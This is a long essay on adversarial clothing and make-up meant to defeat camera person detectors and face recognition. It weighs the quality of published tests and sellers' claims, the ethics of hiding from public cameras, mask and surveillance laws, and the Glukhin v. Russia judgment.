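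Zhou and colleagues partly covered the fourth stage by counting whole clips, though they did not run a tracker. They also tested five detectors on their real videos. The clothes succeeded in 86 per cent of frames against YOLOv3, the detector used to design them, and in 63 per cent against Deformable DETR, the detector least similar to it. They transferred to other detectors better than most earlier clothing did. But an operator could run several detectors on the same video and combine their results, and the wearer would then have to evade them all.

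The best evidence for the fifth stage is *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. The researchers filmed 116 videos of volunteers in groups of two to four and compared the clothing with ordinary clothes, a random pattern and an earlier patch. The clothing evaded several detectors that combine visible and thermal cameras. They took one pair of images per second, 5,220 in all. This sensibly avoids counting near-identical frames as separate successes, but it leaves out the other 24 or so frames each second in which a tracker could have found the wearer.

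None of these studies tested a system that a police force runs, which is understandable when the manufacturer's name is secret. A design that passed all five stages would probably work against an unknown system, but nobody could guarantee it.

### Clothing on sale

Shoppers have much less evidence to judge by than readers of papers. One of the few independent product tests is the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*. A journalist set up an Imou home security camera to send a phone alert whenever it detected a person, then walked past it, first in ordinary clothes and then in each product. The camera sent no alert for any of the four products from the brand Yelo Pomelo or any of the garments from the brand AntiAI Clothing.

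The garments then failed against a program for estimating body pose that the tester had trained with a free Google tool. The test was small and home-made, and Berlin's police surely use something more sophisticated. But their software also works with stick figures, so the failure is more relevant than the success to anyone thinking of wearing one of these garments at Kottbusser Tor.

A pair of glasses meant to defeat face recognition by blocking or reflecting infrared light stopped the tester's iPhone and a colleague's Windows computer from recognising their owners, but the camera still reported a person.

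Unlike most of the academic tests, the Mozilla test checked whether the operator got an alert, which matters more than the number of frames with a detection. But it is very weak evidence, because only one person walked past one camera, and the review reports no comparison with an equally loud shirt that wasn't designed to fool anything. Makers of home cameras probably suppress doubtful detections because customers who get too many false alerts will turn them off, while a bank or a police force may prefer false alarms to missed detections.

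Sellers' figures can be far more impressive. Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) describes noRecognition, a clothing line by Bill Swearingen, who ran 31.7 million digital tests to find patterns that confuse many models at once. In August 2026 he asked for $5,000 on Kickstarter and raised more than $40,000. According to the article, the brand promises patterns that scramble 11 vision models. Swearingen says more modestly that beating any one model is a "solved problem", but the search for one pattern that works across many continues.

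The thirty-one million digital tests belong to the first of the five stages, and the face paint showed how far such results can fall when a real person stands in front of a real camera. Each noRecognition garment also carries a pattern generated for a single buyer, and Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns off the internet so that operators cannot train their software on them. Both precautions are reasonable, but outsiders cannot check the best designs, and a good result for one customer's sweatshirt is little evidence that the next customer's will work.

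Experts who have commented on such products are mostly sceptical. Xue Lin, a co-author of the T-shirt paper, told Quartz that if a heavily optimised research shirt could not reach 60 per cent, shop-bought ones were unlikely to do well. That argument is dated, since research designs have improved a lot and some sellers now use similar methods. Schneier's argument in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) holds up better. He argues that without serious testing there is no reason to trust the clothing, and that even with testing there is no reason to think it will keep working on the next version of the software. A success rate therefore needs a test date and a software version number, and a wearer usually cannot find out when the operator last installed an update.

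### Who wore the clothes

A test can also mislead because of who took part in it. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, examined seven papers on adversarial patches, clothes, caps and glasses, including the Leuven cardboard, the T-shirt and the Maryland sweater. They chose papers that involved human subjects, paying particular attention to those with a lot of press coverage. They could not determine how many people took part in the Leuven study. The other six studies had one, one, three, five, five and ten participants.

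Samples this small support only weak conclusions. If a garment hides ten out of ten randomly chosen wearers, it could still fail on up to 26 per cent of people, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. With one wearer, that figure rises to 95 per cent. The T-shirt test had 928 frames, but extra frames of the same person do not show how the shirt works on a taller or heavier body, or on somebody who wears it loose.

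The participants were not randomly chosen either. Many were the researchers themselves, or their friends and colleagues. Albert and colleagues complain that the clothing tests hardly varied the wearers' height and weight or how they wore the clothes, and that several papers did not report even age or gender. How the clothes are worn matters a lot. When Zhou and colleagues left out the hat that goes with their outfit, success in real videos fell from 86 to 62 per cent of frames, and the share of clips with no detection fell from 40 to 12.5 per cent.

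None of the seven papers described how the researchers obtained consent or whether an ethics board had approved the test. Only one discussed possible harm to participants. Its researchers shone infrared light at people's faces and said they had kept the number of volunteers small because of the medical risk. Albert and colleagues acknowledge that some teams may not have thought of themselves, or their friends, as research subjects. But they argue that a team that makes general claims about the real world should consult an ethics board.

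The newer papers do better in some respects. The Luxembourg study had 20 participants, twice as many as the largest of the seven, and included white, African, South Asian and East Asian people. A university ethics panel approved it, the participants consented, and the team has not released the photographs of painted faces. The Luxembourg Army paid for the research, which participants might well want to know too. The papers on thermal and visible-thermal clothing compared their designs with random patterns and ordinary clothes, so their results are easier to interpret than those of most older papers.

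Zhou and colleagues describe the camera angles, the fabric and the number of clips, but not how many people wore the clothes or whether they consented. Wang and colleagues report neither in their main text. Measurement seems to have improved faster than reporting about the participants. That is a pity, because describing them would take only a paragraph, which is little work compared with the months it takes to simulate the cloth.

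### What researchers and sellers owe the wearer

The wearer suffers most of the harm if the garment fails, and usually cannot test it against the system it needs to defeat. The maker knows how they tested it and where it failed. That difference in knowledge is enough to oblige the maker to be honest about the results. People who approve of police cameras and people who hate them can agree that nobody should go to a demonstration relying on a test result that doesn't measure how well the garment will work there.

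Albert and colleagues say that advocates had approached several of them about using adversarial methods in dangerous, real situations. Those advocates may well have read the press coverage and not the papers. A careful limitations section does little good if the university's video calls the clothing an invisibility cloak, so researchers should take as much care in interviews and titles as in the paper itself. Albert and colleagues would like journals and conferences to require authors to state the limits of their trials in the introduction and conclusion as well as the methods section.

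An honest claim from a seller might read (the numbers are invented): "In August 2026, six people wearing this hoodie walked past two home cameras a total of 40 times, in daylight and 3 to 8 metres away. The cameras sent no alert on 29 of the walks. With an equally bright hoodie in a random pattern, they sent no alert on 6. We have not tested it at night or on any police system, and it does not hide your face." This would fit on a label. It counts walks instead of frames, includes a comparison, and lists what has not been tested. It also reveals nothing about how to make the pattern, so a seller cannot use secrecy as a reason to omit this information.

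If every garment has its own pattern, the seller should test each one, or at least test a sample and report the worst result as well as the average. A seller who keeps customers' email addresses can also repeat the test after a major software update and tell them if the clothes no longer work.

One objection is that many buyers want to make a point and don't expect protection. A critic whom Schneier quotes says that the clothes are a visible sign of resistance even if they don't work perfectly. That seems right, and a seller who offers a shirt as protest art has no duty to state a success rate. It becomes a problem when the same page sells the shirt as both protest and protection and leaves customers to guess which they are buying. Goldstein told Reddit users that nobody should rely on the Maryland sweater to evade detection, and in the same discussion planned to sell it to raise money for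 research. Doing both is fine, provided that the shop's page also includes the warning.

Researchers also have duties to the people who take part in their tests. Volunteers should know who will see the footage, whether their faces will appear in the paper, and how long they have to withdraw. They should also know that someone could use footage of them in adversarial clothing to train a detector to find people dressed like that. If a garment contains a heating element or gives off infrared light, researchers should explain the physical risks. It would be wrong to send volunteers past a live police camera unless they understand that the test may put them on a list. Researchers can avoid that risk by buying a camera and testing the clothing on it instead.

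To improve testing, Albert and colleagues want researchers to include people who face the most surveillance, such as Black people, transgender people and sex workers, because they have the most reason to use the clothes. But police might be tempted to demand videos of these volunteers, or hackers to steal them, and inexperienced researchers may treat the volunteers badly. Albert and colleagues recognise the risk of mistreatment and hope that ethics boards will help. The simplest way to keep the videos from police and hackers is to delete them once the team has counted the detections, though other researchers then cannot check the count. I would accept that loss when volunteers could be arrested, but not when a professor is filming a graduate student.

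Honesty also includes mentioning cheaper alternatives. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that in most situations covering the face gives simpler and stronger anonymity than their paint. A seller of a $770 garment (the top price in Mozilla's review) has a reason not to mention this. But a buyer who fears a watchlist camera needs to know that, where face coverings are legal, a scarf and sunglasses will probably protect them better.

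## Whether it is right to hide from cameras in public streets

A scarf and sunglasses hide a face better than most adversarial clothing does, and nobody objects to them in winter. People object when the wearer's purpose is to hide from cameras rather than to keep warm. The ordinary case is a woman in a democracy who has committed no crime, is on no watchlist, and would not face persecution if the clothing failed, but who doesn't want software to track her. If it is acceptable for her to hide, it is probably acceptable for people with more to fear.

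### Four arguments for hiding

The argument from anonymity goes roughly like this:

1. People keep some claim to privacy in a street, even though anyone there can see them.
2. That claim includes some anonymity. Strangers may look at them, but don't normally learn their names or keep a record of where they go.
3. Software that identifies or tracks everyone who passes takes this anonymity away.
4. People may take harmless steps to keep something they have a claim to.
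5. Therefore people may hide from such software, provided that hiding is harmless.

Some scholars reject a right to privacy in public. In *Performative Privacy*, Skinner-Thompson (2017) cites W. A. Parent, who finds it paradoxical to call something private once it belongs to the public domain. Heidi Reamer Anderson argues that exposure in public deters crime and deception and helps hold governments to account, and that these benefits outweigh the loss of dignity.

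Parent's view makes privacy all or nothing, which is not how people live. A neighbour who sees the woman outside a clinic learns one thing about her, but anyone with a year's record of her walks could work out her illness, her religion and whom she is sleeping with. Hartzog and Selinger, in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, call what she loses "obscurity", the protection people enjoy when facts about them are hard to find or put together. Anderson's objection is more serious because Anderson admits this loss and claims that the cameras bring a larger gain. Whether it is right to hide from them therefore depends on what they achieve.

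The third step is true only of some systems, such as a watchlist camera or a tracker that follows people across a city. It fits Kottbusser Tor poorly because the law bans automated face recognition there, so someone who wears the shirt in that square needs another argument to justify it.

One possible justification for hiding from cameras is that people haven't consented to being filmed. In *Obfuscation*, a book about resisting surveillance with misleading data, Brunton and Nissenbaum (2015) follow an ordinary woman in a large city through her morning. Cameras record her in the hallway and lift of her building, at the cash machine, outside shops, in the underground and at work. She could avoid them in theory, but only by giving up most jobs, most credit and any normal social life, so her presence in the street is not evidence that she agrees to them. On this argument, people need not cooperate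 with something they haven't agreed to.

A pedestrian's lack of consent to street cameras doesn't by itself make it right for her to hide from them. Nobody agrees individually to speed cameras either, and drivers still may not cover their number plates. The lack of consent does defeat the common objection that she accepted the cameras by choosing to walk there.

Brunton and Nissenbaum put more weight on power. The operators of surveillance systems know a lot about the people they watch, who know very little about the operators. Operators can use what they know to refuse someone a job, a loan or a flat. To explain why this power is bad even if nobody abuses it, the book cites the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as security against arbitrary interference. By that definition, a servant is unfree if his master could beat him at will, even if the master never does.

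The argument then has three premises: unaccountable surveillance gives operators the power to interfere arbitrarily with people, people may use modest means to reduce such power over themselves, and hiding from a camera is a modest means. The first premise looks fairly strong at Kottbusser Tor, where outsiders don't know which movements set off an alert or who made the software. Brunton and Nissenbaum add John Rawls's maximin principle, which is to choose the arrangement whose worst outcome is the least bad. They conclude that a just society should let the weaker side hide, within ethical limits, even if this somewhat disadvantages the stronger side.

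In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a critical review of the book, Chilson (2018) replies that powerful people may gain more from hiding than weak ones. On this view, most people are safe because nobody is interested in them, whereas a camera in a lift matters a great deal to someone as famous as Jay-Z. This is a poor objection to adversarial clothing, because a celebrity's problem is being recognised by people, which an adversarial shirt doesn't prevent. The objection may hold for fake social media accounts, another of Chilson's examples. Chilson also accepts that the case for hiding is strongest against unwarranted data collection by governments.

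The last argument for hiding is that software may wrongly match members of some groups more often than others, which exposes them to an unfair risk of a police stop. It is acceptable to avoid an unfair risk without passing it to somebody else, so members of those groups may hide from the software. Alvi Choudhury's ten hours in custody show that the risk is real, though the argument would no longer hold if the error rates became equal and very low.

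The weak point in the case for hiding from cameras is the assumption that hiding lowers a person's risk. In *Privacy Protests*, a law article on people who evade surveillance without having committed a crime, Joh (2013) warns that police tend to read evasion as guilt. In 2019, a man covered his face as he walked past face recognition cameras that the Metropolitan Police were testing in Romford, east London. Officers stopped him, photographed him and, after an argument, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour.

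Some people also attract more suspicion than others. Skinner-Thompson discusses the hoodie. Young people in three British schools pulled up their hoods to avoid the cameras there, and some commentators think a hoodie helped to make George Zimmerman suspicious of Trayvon Martin, the unarmed Black teenager he killed in Florida in 2012. The people with the best reason to avoid the software may therefore suffer the most if others notice them avoiding it. That is a reason not to urge them to hide, though it doesn't make hiding wrong for them.

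### Deception, waste and damage

Each of these arguments allows only hiding that is harmless, or at least modest. Brunton and Nissenbaum examine several ways it might be neither. Their main example is TrackMeNot, a browser extension Nissenbaum helped develop, which hides a person's real web searches among fake ones. Their shorter piece, *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, also mentions HyperFace, a textile by Adam Harvey with a print that face detectors mistake for many faces. A shirt that keeps a detector from finding its wearer withholds information instead of adding false information, but it faces much the same objections.

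After a lecture on TrackMeNot, a woman in the audience said she was deeply troubled by its dishonesty. Immanuel Kant would have agreed with her, since he thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer asking where his intended victim is. Brunton and Nissenbaum answer that most people accept a lie told for a good enough reason, such as resisting a threat. They add that obfuscation needs a legitimate aim to be ethical, but that such an aim is not enough by itself.

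A woman who wears a shirt that hides her from a person detector isn't lying, because she has made no statement. Nobody has asked her whether she is there, and everyone around her can see that she is. Her shirt is more like drawn curtains than a false alibi. HyperFace is closer to a lie, because it feeds the system faces that don't exist. The artist Leo Selvaggio goes further by making lifelike masks of his own face, which are meant to make software identify the wearer as him. Selvaggio agreed to this, but it would be wrong for almost any ordinary passer-by to impersonate somebody who hasn't, because the police might arrest the person being impersonated.

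The charge of waste hardly applies to a shirt that hides one person. It could apply to a print of false faces, since the system may have to check each face and an officer may have to deal with any false alert. Brunton and Nissenbaum would accept noise that overwhelms a system only with convincing evidence that its operator is oppressive or clearly unfair.

They are most tolerant of damage when people spoil only their own data, less tolerant when other people's data suffers, and least tolerant when the whole system stops working. Their example is a public health database, which would become less useful to everyone if people filled it with false entries. The shirt usually affects only the data about its wearer. But a pattern that makes a detector miss chairs and horses, as the Maryland one does, may also hide a child walking beside the wearer. That might put the child in danger on an underground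 platform where software is used to detect people on the track. A parent can accept such a risk for themselves much more easily than for the child.

They also ask whether another method would work as well and raise fewer moral objections. The woman in the square could take another street, complain to the police, join a lawsuit or put on the scarf. Taking another street means giving up the square, and complaints and lawsuits can take years. If the scarf protects her better and deceives nobody, the patterned shirt is harder to justify, because the main thing it adds is its message.

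### Safety that other people pay for

A neighbour might object that the cameras make the square safer, that everyone else gives up some privacy for this, and that the woman in the shirt enjoys the safety without giving up hers. To judge such free riding, Brunton and Nissenbaum ask whether other people can freely use the same method and whether it leaves those who don't use it no worse off. If both are true, they see no wrong. They think a secret method that harms those who don't have it is the hardest to defend.

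Adversarial clothing is only moderately accessible. Anyone may buy it, but some of it is expensive, and noRecognition keeps its best patterns off the internet. Wearing it mostly doesn't leave other people worse off. A watchlist camera compares every face it can find, so the people next to the wearer receive the same scrutiny as before. They could become worse off later if the operator responds with more cameras or more street searches.

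Chilson complains that these are the wrong questions. Economists worry about free riding because a service may disappear if everybody uses it without paying, so the right question is what would happen if everybody wore a pattern that worked. The detection software would be useless, and whatever safety it provides would be gone.

The woman is free riding if she wants the cameras to go on watching everyone else. If she would be glad to see the whole town in these shirts, she is trying to end the scheme, which may be a mistake but isn't free riding. A fair test is whether she would tell her neighbours where to buy one. This also gives a better reason to care whether the method is open to others, since someone who keeps it secret is probably free riding.

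Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers another defence. Nozick imagines that your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. You have enjoyed listening from your window, but he argues that you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, because people can't create a debt by giving you something you didn't ask for. Pedestrians also receive safety from cameras without being able to refuse it, so by the same reasoning they don't owe their cooperation in return. But this defence is too broad, because it would also excuse someone who evades taxes for street lighting.

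The woman's contribution is worth less to a watchlist search than to street lighting, which needs her money. When she hides from the camera, the police lose only the chance to rule out someone they weren't looking for. The Metropolitan Police say they immediately delete the face data of people who don't match the watchlist.

The neighbour has a good reply, which is that nobody knows in advance who is innocent, so airports search every passenger. Brunton and Nissenbaum are less tolerant of people who obscure their data from airport security. But a duty to submit to an airport search doesn't imply a duty to be visible to street cameras. One missed bomb can kill hundreds of people, the search takes minutes, and passengers know that it is happening. Street cameras run all day, mostly to detect lesser crimes, in a place that people can't avoid.

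How much each person gives up also matters. The book cites Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, who observed that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 people spoke of giving up some of "our" liberty for "our" security, when some groups were giving up far more than others. A man whom the software wrongly flags twice a year bears more of the burden of keeping the square safe than a neighbour it has never flagged, so the neighbour is closer to being a free rider than he is, even when he pulls up his hood.

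### Suspects, missing people and nothing to hide

Face recognition cameras help police catch people. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition cameras and officers made 173 arrests, one of which led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people who passed. Without the software, the police would probably have needed far more officers to find those 173 people through stops on the same street, though the figures don't show how many they would have caught anyway or how many were guilty.

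An innocent woman hiding her face would not have prevented any of those arrests, but she can do indirect harm. If innocent people buy evasion clothing, sellers can make a business of it, and people on the watchlist can buy it too. The effect is tiny when only a handful of people wear it, and the shirt may even attract an officer's attention. If thousands wear it, people on the watchlist can also blend in among them, and the harm could be serious. But that many wearers would also show that a lot of people distrust the cameras, which the police ought to know. Joh counts this as one of the social uses of evasion, because it reveals whether people regard a public institution as legitimate.

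Missing people raise a separate problem, because the person hiding may be someone others need to find. A healthy adult can accept that risk for herself. Her family can still tell the police what she was wearing, and an officer who watches the recording will see her. A woman who has left a violent husband may have a good reason not to be found. It would be cruel to choose such a shirt for a confused elderly man, though nobody has suggested doing so.

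The most familiar objection, that people with nothing to hide have nothing to lose, rests on three doubtful assumptions. The first is that people hide only wrongdoing, but they also close the bathroom door for privacy. The second is that watchers make no mistakes, but they made one about Choudhury, who had nothing to hide. The third is that the information will be used only for its current purpose. Brunton and Nissenbaum point out that it can reach people who combine it with other records, so someone who consents now can't know what she is consenting to.

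People may also behave differently when they think somebody is watching. Joh quotes US Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote that such awareness "chills associational and expressive freedoms." Someone may stay away from a legal meeting because they would have to walk past a police camera to get there.

The objection is partly right. Most of the people who walked through Croydon lost nothing they would notice, so an argument that relied on harm to each of them would be weak. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), an article on American privacy law, explains the loss better. Courts judge privacy by what people ordinarily expect, and people can get used to being watched. The law ignores each small intrusion as trivial, people adjust to it, and the next one then looks trivial by comparison. On this account, the woman in the shirt has a reason to object even if this camera never harms her, because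 her objection is evidence that not everyone has got used to being watched.

### When an elected parliament approves the cameras

People in a democracy can vote against a policy they dislike, so it may seem arrogant for one person to exempt herself from cameras that an elected parliament has approved. Berlin's parliament approved its cameras properly, by passing a law that sets limits on them and that opponents can challenge in court.

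But a law that permits the police to film a square doesn't oblige anyone to be easy to film. The law also permits advertisers to put up posters, and people may still look away from them. A legislature can require people to show their faces, and several have, at least at demonstrations. Where there is no such law, the woman isn't disobeying anyone.

Approval does weaken her case in another way. Pettit objects to arbitrary power, but not to power that is controlled by fair law and accountable to the people subject to it. The better the rules for the cameras, the weaker her claim that she is dominated. Those rules differ a good deal between democracies.

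The European Union has the strictest general rules. Its AI Act has banned police from using live face identification in public places since February 2025, with some exceptions. Police may still use it to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, they need a national law that allows it and, except in emergencies, prior approval from a court or independent authority. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser, and the ban doesn't cover behaviour analysis that doesn't identify people, such as Berlin's.

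Britain has no comparable statute yet. Its police have relied on their general powers, within the limits of data protection and human rights law. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where.

The government now wants to legislate, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), dated 4 November, promises tough safeguards and an independent watchdog. The rules would come through a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner supports the plan but says lawmakers must define the safeguards. Digital rights groups had already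 sent the Home Office a list of the human rights protections they consider the minimum, Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported in June.

SC Media reports that the Metropolitan Police planned to expand their cameras into the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, though the campaign group Big Brother Watch had asked them to stop until Parliament passed a law. A Londoner who hides from those cameras this December is not defying Parliament, because it has not yet decided what the police may do with them. If it passes a good law, her case for hiding will have to rest more on the value of anonymity and less on the objection to arbitrary power.

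In the United States, Congress has passed no general law on police face recognition, and the rules depend on the state or city. An American may therefore have a stronger complaint against the cameras in one town than in another.

### Hats, masks and broken cameras

Most people would think it fine for a woman to wear a wide-brimmed hat to avoid cameras. A shirt that defeats a person detector conceals less than the hat, since anybody nearby can still see her face. If the hat is acceptable, it is hard to see why the shirt isn't.

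One possible difference is that hats have other uses, while the pattern exists to defeat software. Joh compares the most extreme methods of evasion to burglar's tools, which suggest little except a crime, but also cites the law professor William Stuntz, who complained that many laws against burglar's tools amount to bans on screwdrivers. The shirt also serves as a protest and, unlike a burglar's tools, is visible the whole time.

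A mask hides its wearer from people as well as from software. If a masked man hits somebody at a demonstration, the victim may never identify him, but if he wears an adversarial shirt instead, witnesses can describe his face and the police can find it on the recording. A mask therefore gives more privacy than the shirt but also takes away more accountability. The shirt interferes only with the automatic part of surveillance, which most worries people who object to mass tracking.

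Breaking the camera is worse than either. It costs money to repair, and it takes the camera away from everybody, including the shopkeeper who asked for it after a robbery. The woman in the shirt decides only for herself. If a whole town wore such shirts, the software would stop working too, but each person would have chosen to wear one. Joh likewise doesn't count destroying cameras as privacy protest, because it is a crime.

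Legislators have mostly worried about masks. In England and Wales, section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 applies where offences seem likely in an area. A senior officer can authorise police there, for up to 24 hours, to order people to remove anything they are wearing "wholly or mainly for the purpose of concealing" their identity. Refusing can mean up to a month in prison. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contains a separate offence of concealing one's identity at a protest in a police-designated area, with exceptions for health, religion and work.

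Several American states have laws against masks, many of them passed in the twentieth century to unmask the Ku Klux Klan. New York's law was older and covered groups of people disguised by "unusual or unnatural attire or facial alteration", so it might have applied to two friends wearing computer-designed face paint together. The state repealed it in 2020. Nassau County, on Long Island, banned masks in 2024, with penalties of up to a year in jail and exceptions for health and religion.

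A patterned shirt probably falls outside most anti-mask laws because it leaves the face bare. Face paint is less clearly exempt, so anyone who plans to wear it to a demonstration should check the local law first. Most citizens have good reason to obey a narrow ban on masks in a crowd that has turned violent, because it protects other people. A broad ban that applies to a peaceful march makes people choose between joining in and staying anonymous, and it is much harder to defend when the police are also using face recognition there.

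Someone who breaks a mask law on principle may want to call it civil disobedience. But Rawls and many others expect civil disobedients to act openly and accept the legal consequences, which is hard to reconcile with trying not to be identified. The person may still be justified, but they will need to argue from the harm they are avoiding.

### Whether fashion replaces politics

Torin Monahan, who studies surveillance, thinks artists who design ways to hide from cameras are solving the wrong problem. "The Right to Hide?", which Monahan summarises in the National Communication Association's *Resisting Surveillance Through Art* (2015), argues that hiding leaves discriminatory surveillance unchallenged. CV Dazzle, Harvey's make-up and hair designs, came with a story about animals that survive by camouflage, which implies that people who don't adapt will become prey, and perhaps deserve to. The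 pictures show privileged white people in tribal-themed face paint, although surveillance mostly marks people of colour as threatening.

Monahan's oddest example is reflective underwear, which artists designed to spoil photographs that men take up women's skirts. It may work, but it makes women responsible for preventing the offence and does nothing about the men who commit it. Monahan (2019), in *Confronting Privilege in Resistance*, sets demanding tests for this kind of art, including whether it can transform systems of oppression. Few shirts or protest placards could pass that last test.

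The summary of Keyes (2021) in *Now You See It* calls anti-surveillance make-up a fashion statement "masquerading as effectual tech resistance". The writer David Brin, in IEET's *Can We Save Freedom by Hiding?*, accuses people who recommend hiding of preaching cowardice. He thinks hiding will fail as sensors improve, and that citizens stay free only if they can watch the powerful in return.

Harvey has moved some way towards the critics. Interviewed by Cerella (2019) in *Dressing for a machine-readable world*, Harvey defends camouflage as something one might wear once or twice a year, like a tuxedo, and calls the object attached to each project a "discussion-generator". But Harvey also says that avoiding computer vision had become limiting, and describes a new installation that uses it. Visitors stand in front of a camera, and software looks for their faces among the 672,000 people in MegaFace,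 a public collection used to train face recognition. At least two visitors found themselves in the collection.

Harvey had given up on individual evasion by the time of *On Computer Vision* (2021), which says that resistance to mass surveillance "can only happen at a collective level". Harvey argues that the tricks that beat the face detectors of 2010 no longer matter, and that attacking a neural network makes it stronger because developers use the attack to improve it.

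The technical part of that argument has only partly held up. The early patterns fail against newer detectors, but Wang and colleagues' tiles show that individuals can still evade detection if they keep changing their clothing as the software changes. Few people can do that, which supports Harvey's political point. A ban on live face recognition protects even people who know nothing about detectors.

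Designers can answer that the clothes were never a substitute for a ban. In *Surveillance Countermeasures*, Howe, who helped develop TrackMeNot, says that some users treat it as a means of expression, like a placard or a petition. Skinner-Thompson builds a legal theory on the same idea, arguing that people who hide in public are often expressing a refusal to be watched and that American law should protect this as speech. To the charge that hiding is individualistic, Skinner-Thompson replies that groups can hide together and that individual refusals help shape what a society regards as normal.

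Judges in the United States may not accept that hiding from cameras is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 2004, a federal appeals court upheld New York's anti-mask law against a Klan group, reasoning that the mask added nothing to the message of the robe and hood. Joh also doubts that the First Amendment would help much. An adversarial shirt might do better in court than the Klan's masks because its pattern is itself the wearer's message.

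Monahan's critique is most useful as advice on how to make such work. An artist can choose different models, drop the story about prey, and say who gets stopped. The critique is less convincing as an objection to wearing the shirt. It would need evidence that people who buy one then feel they have done their part and stay away from the campaign, and the opposite is just as plausible. Weckert's shirt gave journalists something to photograph, and readers abroad learned of 30 cameras at a Berlin roundabout. A shirt can't challenge the law in court, as the Greens and the Left did, but the two efforts compete for little except attention.

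The defence of hiding as protest covers only conspicuous clothing, which the police will also notice. A pattern that passes for ordinary camouflage may hide its wearer well, but people who see it won't learn that the wearer objects to anything. The wearer can still appeal to anonymity or to the risk of a false match.

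## Hiding from the cameras of authoritarian states

A woman in Berlin whose adversarial shirt fails to hide her from a camera loses some anonymity and may have an awkward conversation with a police officer, while a demonstrator in Moscow can end up in a police cell. Where an operator punishes people for what they say or who they are, hiding from its cameras is self-protection and hardly needs a theory of privacy to justify it. But anyone who dislikes the police can call them persecutors. Documented cases show what persecution with cameras looks like, and how little adversarial clothing could have done about some of it.

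### Making people legible

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) borrows the word "legibility" from James C. Scott, who studied how states came to know their subjects. Villages once had their own customs for naming people and holding land, which made little sense to outsiders. States replaced these customs with standard records that officials could keep and read centrally. Face recognition makes a crowd legible in a similar way. A police officer could always compare a face with a photograph, but software can do this for everyone who passes.

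Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Detection and recognition software makes people readable on a scale that human watchers could never manage.
2. Those who deploy it, such as police, employers and landlords, usually have power over the people it reads.
3. Those people often cannot opt out or vote on it, because operators introduce it too fast and too widely for democratic control.
4. Someone with no other way to refuse may have a good reason to make the software fail.
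5. Engineers therefore shouldn't assume that whoever attacks such a system is in the wrong.

They illustrate the third step with Clearview AI, a company that collected pictures from the internet so that its software could, at least in theory, identify anyone's face. To opt out, people had to send the company a picture of their government ID. The step is even stronger in an authoritarian state, where voters cannot elect a party that would take the cameras down.

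The fourth step needs more support. The registers that help a state conscript young men also help it vaccinate children and pay pensions. Scott thought legibility led to disaster when officials had too much faith in grand plans, the state was willing to force those plans on people, and society was too weak to resist. We can therefore judge from legibility how much power an operator has, but not whether the operator uses it badly.

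Albert and colleagues also point out that a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. The argument from legibility cannot distinguish them either, since neither person voted on the cameras. To tell them apart, we have to look at what the operator does with the cameras and what the person in the mask is doing.

### A cardboard figure on the Moscow underground

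On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for repeatedly breaking the rules on protests. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. The pictures didn't identify him, but within two days the police had his name and address. On 30 August they went to his home, didn't find him, and arrested him about an hour later at an underground station. He says they told him that the face recognition cameras had identified him. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for not notifying the authorities of a demonstration involving a "quickly (de)assembled object".

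These details come from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez call it the court's first judgment on face recognition. The judges ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression.

Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to keep a record of it. The Court inferred that they had, because they identified him so quickly, there was no other explanation and the government did not deny it. Russian law let the police use the technology for any offence, however minor, and the government could not point to any procedure for authorising or supervising its use. Glukhin had been peaceful and had put nobody in danger, so the Court found no "pressing social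 need" to identify and track him in this way.

By September 2020, all of Moscow's roughly 175,000 public cameras had live face recognition. The judgment quotes OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project, which found that in 2020 it became common for police to arrest people after a protest. They took people from workplaces and university classes, and one person from a school lesson. Some people learned of the charge against them more than six months after the protest. Even a small fine mattered, because repeated fines can lead to the criminal charge that Kotov faced. By August 2023, the authorities were known to have used face recognition against dissenters in at least 595 cases, including 141 preventive detentions.

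An adversarial shirt would probably not have protected Glukhin, because the police started with photographs of his face. Face paint might have prevented a match, but he would also have had to wear it on every underground journey for the next week. Demonstrators want people to see their protest, but may then have to hide from cameras for months.

The ruling did not give him much either. It came almost four years after his arrest and ordered Russia to pay him €9,800 plus €6,400 in costs, but by then Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights and passed a law against carrying out new judgments.

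The judgment's wider effect is also uncertain, because the Court declined to decide whether police may use face recognition in general. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, notes that the Court considered the technology highly intrusive but objected to its use on protesters only when detailed rules and adequate safeguards were missing. Another case note, also titled *Glukhin v. Russia*, calls this focus on safeguards "procedural fetishism" and warns that it could legitimise mass surveillance, including of protests. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, whom the judgment quotes, had gone further in 2020, recommending that states never use the technology to identify people at peaceful assemblies.

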